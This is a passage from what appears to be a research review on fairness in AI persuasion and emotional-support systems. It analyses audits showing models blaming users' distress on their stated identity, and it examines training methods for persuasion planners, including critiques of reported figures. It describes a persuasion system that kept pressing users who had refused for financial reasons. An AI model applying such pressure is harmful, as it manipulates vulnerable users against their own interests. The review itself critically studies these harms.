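Many of these experiments could establish an average effect with ease and still miss a substantial difference between groups. Suppose that $N$ people take part, half of them talk with the persuasive system, and the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of the average effect is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Now divide everyone into two equal groups, such as richer and poorer, and compare the effect in one group with the effect in the other. Each effect comes from only half the people, and both contribute error to the difference:

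$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N/2}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is twice the standard error of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. A difference half that size takes 16 times the sample. Unequal groups raise the standard error further, to $2\sigma/\sqrt{Nq(1-q)}$ if the smaller group is a share $q$ of the sample.

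The next table applies this to a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people reach, assuming an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| What the experiment should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | about 800 |
| A 10-point difference in effect between two equal groups | about 3,100 |
| A 5-point difference between two equal groups | about 12,600 |
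| A 5-point difference when one group is a fifth of the sample | about 19,600 |

By the same calculation, the book experiment could reliably detect a difference in the chatbot's effect between two equally sized groups of readers only if that difference was at least about 18 points. If the effect had been 34 points for readers without a degree and 44 points for those with one, a test would probably not have found the difference significant.

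The second petition experiment, with 9,950 people, was large enough to detect a difference in effect of about seven points between the richer and poorer halves of the sample. Hackenburg and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could test for this difference. A null result would rule out a large income gap in the effect on petition signing, but a gap of several points could remain.

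The stock-ranking experiment had no group without an AI, so comparing experience levels needs fewer people than comparing two added effects, but the experiment was still too small. The difference in movement towards the AI was 0.28 standard deviations. If that is the true difference, a study with 152 less experienced and 88 more experienced people would detect it only about 55 per cent of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that experience doesn't matter.

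As with the simulated income gap, a confidence interval is more useful than a statement of "no difference". Researchers would also need to choose the groups in advance. Testing income, education, age, AI literacy and five personality traits at the 5 per cent threshold gives about a 37 per cent chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent.

### Persuadable people and badly served people

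A system can give one group a worse experience without persuading that group any less. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, introverts rated the introverted model as less competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than extraverts did, yet their opinions moved about as much. A researcher who measured only opinion change would miss that difference, while one who measured only satisfaction could wrongly infer a gap in persuasion. People also misjudged what persuaded them. They rated a model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more after talking with one that disagreed.

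A group that is easier to persuade isn't necessarily served worse. Less experienced investors moved their rankings further towards the AI's, but the researchers had chosen stocks that could reasonably be ranked in any order, so these investors didn't necessarily end up with worse choices. They would still be at greater risk if someone gave the AI a bad ranking to promote.

Salvi and colleagues tested whether persuasion served people badly by measuring an outcome that mattered to them. They offered participants \$1 in place of their chosen book, then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. After the reveal, the share who kept the book fell by about five points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a non-significant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. If that fall were larger among participants with less education or less experience of AI,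 the chatbot would be leaving them with more choices they later regretted, even if it persuaded every group equally often.

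## Do supportive systems treat the same message differently when the user's identity changes?

Several supportive systems do. In recent tests, some language models were much more likely to attribute a person's distress to their identity if the person claimed to be, for example, an immigrant or transgender. But the models replied to people in distress about equally often and equally safely whoever those people said they were.

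These results come from counterfactual audits, in which researchers keep the user's message the same, change only the stated identity or background, and compare the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same method in a 2004 study of hiring. They sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

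### What the audit attributes to the system

A researcher can test whether a stated identity changes a model's reply by sending the same message, such as "I can't keep up with the rent and I've stopped sleeping", once after "I'm White" and once after "I'm an immigrant". The test doesn't use a simulated user, so a user scripted to be resistant can't cause the replies to differ. If the replies differ consistently across many such pairs, the system must be treating the two identity statements differently. The judge that scores the replies usually sees the identity too, so it may still score equally good replies differently.

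Comparing the replies to a single pair of messages that differ only in the user's identity is weak evidence of bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or a branch of engineering. The mix of education and engineering answers depended on the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the request said "some" instead of "5". Audits therefore need many messages, and better audits also test a harmless added sentence, such as "I'm a teacher", to measure how much any added sentence changes the replies.

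The method's main limit is that real groups also write differently. Let $Y(x,a)$ be the score of the reply to message $x$ when the user's stated identity is $a$. The gap between the average scores of two real groups, $a$ and $b$, then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{x\sim a}\left[Y(x,a)-Y(x,b)\right]}_{\text{same messages, different identity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{x\sim a}\left[Y(x,b)\right]-\mathrm{E}_{x\sim b}\left[Y(x,b)\right]}_{\text{same identity, different messages}}$$

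Here $x\sim a$ means messages written by members of group $a$. A counterfactual audit estimates only the part in which the identity changes. If a system responds poorly to a dialect, the effect appears in the other part, so the audit doesn't measure it even though the system is at fault.

The same limit makes the audit a poor tool for studying the gaps by openness, extraversion and neuroticism in simulated support. Introverts, for example, rarely say that they are introverted. The trait shows in how much they write and what they leave out, and the audit holds both fixed.

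Audits also usually test only one reply. Eloundou and colleagues point out that nobody can replay a whole conversation under a different name, because once the first reply changes, the user might answer differently. Persuasion and emotional support take many turns, so a small difference at the start could grow or fade.

### Names and race in the 2024 audits

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI audited real ChatGPT conversations by changing the user's stored name to suggest a different gender or race, then having a language model compare the replies. They tested six models on 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV, and found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of the replies. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of reply pairs, after subtracting cases where chance produced the reverse stereotype. The highest rate was just over 2 per cent, for story-writing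 with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

For emotional support, *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) is the more instructive early study because it tested both inserted identities and real authors. The researchers took 11 Reddit posts asking for mental health advice, with no clue to the author's identity, and added either a direct statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or an indirect cue, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy score was 0.53 for the original posts and between 0.47 and 0.55 for the eight altered versions. Scores for paid crowdworkers' replies to the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

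The gap was clearer with real posts. GPT-4's replies to authors it took to be Black scored 2 to about 15 per cent lower than its replies to authors it took to be White or couldn't place, depending on the prompt. For authors it took to be Asian, they scored 5 to 17 per cent lower. But GPT-4 had to guess race from the posts themselves, so the posts differed in content. The lower scores may reflect the author's apparent race, the topic or the writing style. The groups were also uneven, with 253 posts from authors inferred to be Black and only 47 from those inferred to be White.

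Gabriel and colleagues tried several prompts, and with GPT-4 only one left no significant racial difference in empathy. It told the model to use the race, gender and age of the message's author. The prompt met the team's standard of fairness, which was equal scores. The team didn't check how the model used this information, and later audits suggest that how it is used matters a good deal.

### Explaining distress by identity

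In *CompAlssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how models explain a person's distress. They used 654 Reddit posts expressing suicidal thoughts, 153 expressing loneliness or distress without suicidal content, and 500 posts about self-harm from a second dataset. They excluded every post that already mentioned the poster's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status, so any link between identity and distress in a reply would have to come from the model.

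Each post appeared in 16 versions. Nine began with a sentence stating a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four with one stating a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two began with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", and one had no added sentence. Six models answered every version under two prompts, producing about 251,000 replies. One prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply, and the other gave detailed safety instructions written with a clinician.

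Under the simple prompt, identity hardly affected safety. With one exception, refusal rates, which included empty reassurance, differed by no more than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities within any model and dataset. Models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis contacts at nearly the same rates for both groups. The share of replies with at least one fault on a 29-item risk checklist differed by at most 2.4 points, except for Gemini-3.8-Flash on the self-harm posts (14 per cent against 11). Safety varied far more between models. Phi-4-mini recognised suicide risk half the time, and Gemini-3.8-Flash did so at least 96 per cent of the time.

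The models' explanations did differ by the writer's identity. On posts with suicidal thoughts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 4.6 per cent of replies to marginalised writers and 0.5 per cent of replies to majority ones. On self-harm posts, the rates were 8.7 and 0.3 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B's rates were almost identical, at 4.8 and 0.5 per cent on the suicidal-thoughts posts and 8.9 and 0.2 per cent on the self-harm posts. GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama-3.1-8B had gaps of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the same direction. Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity, but it missed half the suicide risk, so its low rate hardly makes it a better supporter.

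The averages over the six models show how much the replies varied with the identity the writer stated. The last column gives the share of replies that offered an identity-specific resource, such as a helpline for LGBTQ+ people.

| Stated identity | Distress blamed on identity, suicidal posts (%) | Same, distress posts (%) | Same, self-harm posts (%) | Specific resource, suicidal posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
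| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Black | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Lesbian | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 18.2 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Bisexual | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Straight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
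| None stated | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Immigrants account for about a third of the cases with marginalised identities in the two larger sets of posts. In the worst case, 34 per cent of Gemini-3.8-Flash's replies to immigrants on the self-harm posts blamed their distress on being an immigrant. Yet immigrants were among the least likely to be referred to help meant for them. The judge also flagged 0.6 per cent of replies to suicidal posts with no stated identity, where there was no identity to blame, so rates as low as the 0.3 per cent for Muslims can't be distinguished from background error.

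In one flagged example, the writer had described recent surgery, trouble with a relationship and worries about rent. After "I'm White", the reply listed "financial worries" among the causes of distress. In the corresponding sentence after "I'm an immigrant", the model left out that cause, which the writer had given, and listed "your immigration status" instead.

GPT-5-nano judged the replies. One of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 24 of the 25 flagged cases and all 25 unflagged ones. This is good evidence that the flagged cases are real, but weaker evidence that the judge found them all, because a sample of 25 with no misses is still compatible with up to 11 per cent of unflagged replies being misses. If even 3 per cent of the unflagged replies to marginalised writers on the self-harm posts should have been flagged, the true rate would be nearly double the measured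 one.

With the clinician's prompt, models rarely blamed identity. They did so in 0.3 per cent of replies to marginalised writers on the Reddit posts and 0.8 per cent on the self-harm posts, and they offered crisis contacts 93 to 100 per cent of the time. For anyone in crisis, the prompt requires a reply of under about 150 words that directs the person to human help and gives no general advice, but it contains no instruction about identity. Such a reply has little room for explanations of any kind, and the models also mentioned identity less often in helpful ways. They might start blaming identity again in a longer conversation.

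Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported guess can be correct. People usually mention what they think is relevant, so someone who opens with "I'm an immigrant" may well mean that it has to do with the problem. The audit adds the sentence to posts by people who never wrote it, so a guess may be right less often there than in real use. But this defence of the models would apply equally to "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher", which they mostly ignored, and it doesn't excuse leaving out the rent.

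### A smaller study of ChatGPT

The same asymmetry appeared when people rather than a language model judged the replies. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.3 each of 50 real questions from a counselling website in three forms: as written, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. They ran each form three times, for 450 replies, and counted a behaviour as present if it appeared in any run.

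| Behaviour (questions out of 50) | No statement | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Dwelt on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Discriminatory treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A nine-to-zero split between paired questions would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the difference in unnecessary focus on identity is probably real. The two-to-zero split in discriminatory treatment could easily be chance. The three-run rule flags a question if any of its three replies dwells on identity, so the share of flagged questions can overstate how often individual replies do so. The nine flagged questions correspond to between 9 and 27 of the 150 replies, or 6 to 18 per cent.

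When one gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that gay men often use humour to shield themselves from social pressure. When a lesbian mother asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, all three replies comforted her but gave practical advice only after she asked again. When the question didn't mention an identity, she didn't have to ask twice. Callihoo and colleagues otherwise found the practical guidance broadly comparable across the three versions. The coders could hardly avoid knowing which version they were reading, since the replies often mentioned the identity, and what counts as "unnecessary" is a matter of judgement. They agreed on about 85 per cent of labels before discussing the rest.

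### Profiles in memory and the evidence on income

Many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so a user's background can affect a reply even if the user doesn't mention it in that conversation. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested 15 models with stored profiles. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 characters. In one pair, the advantaged version is a white male historian with an endowed chair and inherited wealth, and the disadvantaged version is a Black woman who teaches part-time at three colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for research materials.

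With one of these profiles in memory, each model took a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding that psychologists had designed for people. The questions concern what a third person would feel in some situation, so the user's background shouldn't affect the answer. These are the percentages correct for the seven models with a significant difference between the two kinds of profile:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
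|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.55 | 75.96 | 70.81 | 5.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 | 5.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 | 2.73 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85 | 64.91 | 62.24 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.79 | 64.42 | 62.31 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.85 | 83.33 | 82.03 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64 | 58.69 | 65.56 | −6.87 |

Six of these models did better with advantaged users, but the model with the widest gap did better with disadvantaged users. The other eight models had no significant gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap amounts to less than one of the test's 33 questions, and having any profile in memory lowered its score far more than the difference between profiles did. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

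The profiles behind these gaps differ in race, gender, education, family and connections as well as wealth, so the gaps can't be attributed to wealth alone. Fang and colleagues tested stated income separately, comparing incomes above \$200,000 and incomes below \$15,000 with the range between. Neither made a significant difference in any of three models (the smallest p-value was 0.12). This is limited evidence that income has no effect, because only one of the three, Llama 4 Maverick, had shown a gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles. The team also used just ten base profiles for this test and never compared the two extremes with each other.

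Other evidence on income is even more limited. Haider, Gorti and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Equity in LLMs*, searched 3,626 posts about stress and wellbeing for signs of the writer's circumstances and tagged only 30 mentions of low income and six of high income. They then asked models questions about such groups rather than comparing the models' replies to members of those groups. So it remains unsettled whether a supportive system serves poorer people worse because they are poor, just as it is unsettled whether a charity persuasion system succeeds less often with them.

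Fang and colleagues also built 81 profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race, and gave some of the models a second test in which the user asks for advice on handling an emotion. The direction of the differences depended on the model. On the understanding test, Mistral Large 2 was about six percentage points less accurate with Muslim users than with Christian users, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about three points more accurate with Muslim users, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the advice test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse answers than men, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on gave women slightly better answers.

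The evidence for many of the smaller differences is weak. The intervals that the paper labels as 95 per cent extend only about 1.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, which makes them roughly 80 per cent intervals. Some exclude zero even though the p-value beside them is above 0.1. The evidence is much stronger for the results for Mistral with Muslim users and Claude with women, which both have p-values below 0.001.

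### Age, gender and culture

The effect of one attribute, such as age or gender, can depend on what else the model is told about the user. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 315 personas that combined six age bands, four genders and eight cultural regions, any of which could be left unstated. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, predicted the emotion in each of 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and wrote a reply.

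The team scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: emotional warmth, interpretation of the person's experience, and exploration of feelings the person hadn't mentioned. It measured an attribute's effect as the average change in score when the attribute was added, first alone and then among other attributes. Telling Llama-3-70B only that the user was 55 or over lowered its exploration score by 0.67, a third of the scale. When the persona could also include a gender and a culture, the effect of age was almost zero (0.003). The effects of gender varied almost as much as before, ranging from −0.51 to 0.18, compared with −0.61 to 0.13 when gender was added alone. Testing one attribute at a time can therefore overstate its effect in a fuller profile, at least for age.

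The results for culture are harder to interpret. The models inferred weaker emotions for users from Confucian cultures, and Llama's replies to them used words such as "filial" and "piety" more often. But Malik and colleagues describe the task as writing a reply tailored to the persona, so some of the difference is what they asked for. The models also matched the recorded emotion only 12 to 18 per cent of the time to begin with, so a change in their guesses doesn't necessarily make them less accurate.

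### When equal empathy scores hide unequal replies

The three-part empathy score comes from a framework called EPITOME, which Gabriel and colleagues also used. Its interpretation part measures whether a reply conveys an understanding of what the person is going through, but not whether that understanding is correct. In one post from the audit by Goel and colleagues, the writer had always supported their friends and now felt alone. When the post stated no identity, the reply blamed one-sided friendships. When it included "I'm Black", the reply said that Black people are often expected to be the strong ones. Both replies could earn the same score because both offer an interpretation, but only the first is based on what the writer had said.

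Goel and colleagues conclude that a rise in measured empathy towards marginalised users may partly consist of such guesses. Their conclusion also casts doubt on the prompt that removed GPT-4's racial differences in empathy, since telling a model to use someone's race encourages this kind of reply.

Supportive systems should still adapt some replies to the user's identity. A helpline for transgender people may be useful to a transgender writer but not to most others. Discrimination contributes to distress in many marginalised groups, so a supporter who ignored it would sometimes overlook a cause of the user's distress. Malik and colleagues ask whether every user should get the same empathy, but leave the question open.

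The studies separate fitting differences from biased ones in several ways. Before testing, Fang and colleagues asked people whether two users with different backgrounds might reasonably answer a question differently, and removed nine of the 42 questions on that basis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 4.8 points on the full test but only 1.3 on the remaining 33 questions. DeepSeek-R1's gap grew from 4.2 to 5.1, so the removed questions can't explain it. The method works only when there is a right answer, and there rarely is one in an open conversation about someone's troubles.

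Malik and colleagues compared the models with survey findings on how emotions vary between groups, and found only a loose match. But a close match wouldn't have shown fair treatment, because an older person may be furious even if older people report less anger on average.

For open conversation, Goel and colleagues use a more practical test, which is whether anything in the message supports a link to the user's identity. They recorded separately whether a reply mentioned the identity, offered a specific resource, or named identity as a cause, and used only the last as their main measure of harm. Callihoo and colleagues similarly distinguished acknowledging an identity from dwelling on it when the question gave no reason to. Under either rule, a model may ask an immigrant whether their status has anything to do with how they feel, but may not tell them that it does.

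Neither study collected reactions from people with the identities it tested. Some might find an unprompted mention of racism or migration perceptive, and others might stop talking to a system that had misread them. The posts in these audits can't show how such users would react, because the researchers added identities that the original posters didn't have or hadn't mentioned.

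## Can training narrow the gaps, and what does it cost?

Training can narrow some gaps among simulated users but widen others. In emotional support, the planner UDP gained most with introverted, conservative and neurotic users, whom earlier planners had served worst. In charity persuasion, it gained most with well-off users and did slightly worse with those short of money. The developers of these methods haven't tested whether persona gaps also narrow among real people.

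A higher success rate with reluctant users is also ambiguous, because the system may have learned either to answer their concerns or to press them harder.

### Practising with 40 simulated users

Zhang and colleagues attribute PPDPP's uneven results to its training with a single simulated user that has no particular character. They train their own planner, TRIP, with 40 varied simulated users, and also give it a language model's notes on what the user wants and will probably bring up next.

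Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Version | Charity SR | Bargaining SR | Sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 0.323 | 0.586 | 0.314 |
| One practice user, with notes | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.351 |
| Ten practice users, no notes | 0.470 | 0.638 | 0.354 |
| Ten practice users, with notes | 0.473 | 0.670 | 0.354 |
| 40 practice users, no notes | 0.513 | 0.699 | 0.388 |
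| TRIP (40 practice users, with notes) | 0.553 | 0.689 | 0.410 |

Most of the improvement came from practising with varied users. Without notes, practising with 40 users raised the charity success rate by 19 percentage points over PPDPP. Adding the notes raised it by another four points, or by less than one point with only ten practice users. The charity rates are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests that each version had one conversation with each of the 300 test users. If so, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about four points, so the notes may have had no effect.

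These results show that TRIP succeeds more often, but not that it narrows the gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe its improvements as balanced across personas, but equal improvements would leave the gaps unchanged. They report each group's success rate only in a chart.

TRIP uses different strategies with different kinds of user. Zhang and colleagues represented each conversation's sequence of strategies as a point and measured the distances between points. TRIP's sequences were closer together for users with the same persona (an average distance of 16.1) than for users with different personas (20.3). PPDPP's were slightly further apart for users with the same persona (19.4) than for users with different personas (17.3).

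But the test users came from the same 20 types as the practice users, and GPT-3.5 played both, so some of TRIP's advantage could come from having trained on GPT-3.5's versions of these characters. Zhang and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers talk with TRIP, PPDPP and a plain model, and TRIP did best. This is some evidence that the improvement carries over to people, but 20 crowdworkers are too few to compare groups.

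Versions trained with several different practice users learned more slowly than PPDPP for about the first 400 conversations, then overtook it.

In bargaining, the improvement also means lower prices for sellers. Among the deals that closed, the average sale-to-list ratio rose from 0.54 with PPDPP to 0.59 with TRIP. For the road bike with a \$285 asking price and a \$142 target, that lowers the sale price from about \$208 to \$200. If TRIP closes the gap in deals with reluctant sellers, more of them will sell, but probably for less than they would have received with PPDPP.

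### Guessing the persona

UDP, from He, Liao and colleagues, chooses each move in three stages:

1. **Guess the persona.** UDP starts with random noise as its estimate of the user. After each reply, a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into data in small steps) removes a tenth of the noise, guided by everything the user has said so far. UDP compares the result with a stored list of personas and picks the closest.
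2. **Predict the reaction to each strategy.** UDP represents the user's replies as a path that starts at zero and ends at the guessed persona.
3. **Choose.** The planner combines the conversation, the guessed persona and the predicted reactions, and picks a strategy.

The predicted reply at turn $t$ is a weighted average:

$$\mu_t = \frac{T-t}{T-t+1}\,(z_{t-1} + z_a) + \frac{1}{T-t+1}\,z_T.$$

Here $T$ is the turn limit of ten, and $z_{t-1}$, $z_a$ and $z_T$ represent the user's last reply, the candidate strategy and the persona. The persona's weight is 1/10 at the first turn, 1/5 at the sixth and 1 at the tenth. The formula therefore predicts the same reaction to every strategy at the last turn, so the second stage can't help with the final move.

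He, Liao and colleagues trained UDP's first two stages on simulated conversations with known personas, 800 for charity and 400 for support. They then trained the planner through self-play, with a weighting scheme meant to train it more on difficult personas. UDP predicts a user's persona from the same list they used to create the test users, but a real person may not match any persona on it.

UDP's overall success rate was 0.598 in charity, compared with 0.495 for TRIP, and 0.832 in support, compared with 0.808. These are the changes by group, relative to TRIP:

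| Simulated users | Change in SR | Equivalent in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted (support) | +0.125 | 8 of 64 |
| Conservative (support) | +0.109 | 7 of 64 |
| Neurotic (support) | +0.769 as printed, probably +0.077 | 5 of 65 |
| Well-off (charity) | +0.25 | 10 of 40 |
| Rejective (charity) | +0.20 | 8 of 40 |
| Rational (charity) | +0.10 | 4 of 40 |
| Financially tight (charity) | "slight" decline | not stated |
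| Emotional (charity) | "slight" decline | not stated |

The printed gain of 77 points for UDP over TRIP with neurotic users can't be right. It would mean that TRIP's success rate with them was at most 23 per cent. Neurotic users are half of the test, so even if TRIP succeeded with everyone else, its overall rate would be at most 62 per cent, well below the 80.8 per cent in the same paper. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, since a gain of five conversations in 65 is 0.0769, or about 7.7 points.

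With that correction, the gains for all three support groups are still larger than the overall gain of 2.4 points. The opposite groups must have gained less or declined, so the gaps narrowed. But this evidence is weak, because each gain amounts to only five to eight conversations, and most of the improvement in all three groups could come from the one test character who was introverted, conservative and neurotic.

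### Who lost in the charity task

The reported charity changes are inconsistent. Each attribute divides the 80 test conversations in half, so the changes for two opposite groups must average to the overall change. If rational users gained ten points and emotional users declined at all, the overall gain was less than five points. Well-off users gained 25 points, so financially tight users must have lost more than 15, which is more than a slight decline.

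The headline results, averaged over five runs, show an overall gain of 10.3 points. By that figure, financially tight users lost about four points, but emotional users gained about eleven instead of losing. He, Liao and colleagues may have measured the declines against a planner other than TRIP, or taken the numbers from different runs.

If the declines are relative to TRIP, success shifted towards well-off users by more than 25 points. UDP may have closed or reversed TRIP's income gap rather than widened it, because He, Liao and colleagues list well-off users among those with whom the earlier planners did poorly.

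He, Liao and colleagues suggest that UDP practised too much with other kinds of user. That is plausible, since extra practice with one persona leaves less for the rest. But the rule they print for choosing practice partners does the opposite of what they intended. Every persona $j$ starts with the same weight $w_j$, and a higher weight makes the program choose it more often. After each conversation with persona $j$, the weight changes as follows:

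$$w_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_j + 1 & \text{if the conversation succeeds,} \\ w_j - 1 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Under the printed rule, a persona that usually agrees comes up more and more often, and a difficult one disappears from practice. If all weights started at 10, the weight of a persona with eight successes in ten conversations would rise to 16, and the weight of one with eight failures would fall to 4. The most likely explanation is that the plus and minus signs are swapped in print but correct in the program. If the program follows the printed rule, UDP practised mainly with easy users and the suggested reason for the declines is wrong.

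The weighting raised the average success rate only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.598 in charity and from 0.774 to 0.791 in support.

### Which version produced the support result?

He, Liao and colleagues also tested UDP with parts removed. The complete system scored 0.791 in support, and a reduced version that didn't predict the user's reactions scored 0.832. UDP's main reported result matches the reduced version's score and its soft success rate of 0.774, so the reduced version seems to be the one that beat TRIP in support. The complete system would have finished slightly behind TRIP's 0.808.

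They suggest that distressed people's reactions are too unpredictable for the second stage to help. In the charity task, the complete system did best, and removing the second stage lowered its success rate from 0.598 to 0.525. Guessing the persona may therefore help in both tasks, but only the charity task provides evidence that predicting reactions helps.

UDP's success in support also has a drawback for the user, because it spends longer comforting people before it suggests anything. Its conversations averaged 7.6 turns, compared with 6.8 for TRIP. Three annotators compared replies from 50 test cases. They preferred UDP's comforting in 51 per cent of comparisons and TRIP's in 3 per cent, but they preferred TRIP's suggestions in 19 per cent and UDP's in 11 per cent. Overall, they preferred UDP in 31 per cent and TRIP in 19 per cent. A neurotic user might welcome the extra comfort, but someone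 who wanted practical advice could be worse off.

### Training against users who resist

Varied practice doesn't help much if all the simulated users give in too easily. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by training the simulated user as well. In its method, MASP, the system and the simulated user take turns training, the system to persuade the user and the user to resist.

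MASP describes the user's state of mind in words (what they believe, want and intend) and with three numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. It measures progress, $s$, from the user's own starting state towards a fixed target. In charity, the target for everyone is a person who trusts the charity, wants to help children and intends to donate now. The rewards for the system and the user at each turn are

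$$r_{\text{system}} = \Delta s - 0.25\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2, \qquad r_{\text{user}} = -\Delta s + 0.5\,q.$$

The system earns reward for moving the user towards the target and loses reward when its estimate $\hat z$ of the user's state is far from $z$, the state inferred by a better-informed model. The user earns reward for resisting persuasion and for behaving rationally. A judge sets $q$ to 1 if the user's reply is rational and −1 if it isn't. The judge's instructions define a rational user as one who changes their mind when given a concrete, honest reason and resists otherwise.

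These weights are for the charity task. In the support and bargaining tasks, the weight on $q$ is zero, so those users received no reward for being rational. Only a penalty for drifting too far from imitated human dialogue discouraged them from refusing everything.

The next table gives the results for the larger of two versions, which has four billion parameters. "Rational success" counts a success only if the user's replies up to that point were consistently rational. "Planner only" has the same hand-written aids as MASP but no training against a resisting user, and "imitation" only copies human dialogue.

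| Task and method | Soft users, SR | Soft users, rational success | Hard users, SR | Hard users, rational success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, MASP | 0.859 | 0.556 | 0.788 | 0.566 |
| Charity, planner only | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| Charity, imitation | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
| Support, MASP | 0.990 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Support, planner only | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.980 | 0.918 |
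| Support, imitation | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.333 |
| Bargaining, MASP | 0.689 | 0.073 | 0.621 | 0.259 |
| Bargaining, planner only | 0.431 | 0.020 | 0.315 | 0.091 |
| Bargaining, imitation | 0.646 | 0.045 | 0.558 | 0.234 |

In charity and support, "hard" users are those trained to resist, but they were clearly harder only in charity. In support, where feeling "somewhat better" counts as success, MASP and the planner-only system succeeded slightly more often with hard users. In bargaining, the seller trained to resist was easier for the buyer than the imitation seller, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the seller trained to resist soft and the imitation seller hard.

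MASP had the highest success rate throughout, but many of its successes came from users who gave in without a good reason. This was true of 28 per cent of its agreements with hard charity users and about 89 per cent of its deals with soft sellers. The judge seems fairly reliable for the charity dialogues, where it agreed with human annotators on 92 per cent of turns.

MASP's results also depend heavily on its hand-written aids. One aid prompts the system to ask for a commitment. With soft charity users, it raised MASP's success rate from 0.707 to 0.859 but left rational success at 0.556, so the net gain consisted entirely of agreements that failed the rationality standard. Without any of these aids, MASP's success rates were 0.606 with soft users and 0.626 with hard ones, close to those for imitation alone.

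The charity test included 99 hard-user conversations. In these, MASP led the planner-only system in rational success by 18 points (95 per cent interval 4 to 32) and imitation by 11 points (95 per cent interval −2 to 24). Liu, Zhang and colleagues report no results by persona, so MASP may handle resistance better in general without narrowing any gap between groups.

MASP failed with 21 of the 99 hard users, and 20 of those conversations contained at least three refusals. Eight involved financial constraints and ten involved repeated pressure, with some overlap. In some, the system kept asking after the user had clearly refused for financial reasons. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it should give such users more information or end the conversation respectfully. But the reward doesn't favor stopping, because the target is still a person who intends to donate now, even when the user can't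 afford it.

### Training favours fewer strategies and more pressure

More varied practice can also make a planner rely more heavily on its preferred strategies. Huang and colleagues trained or ran four planners with and without diverse personas, and scored how strongly each planner preferred particular strategies over others that would suit the conversation. Across three tasks and three language models, the score was higher with diverse personas in all 36 comparisons. The average increase was 0.28, on scores that ranged from 0.55 to 2.97.

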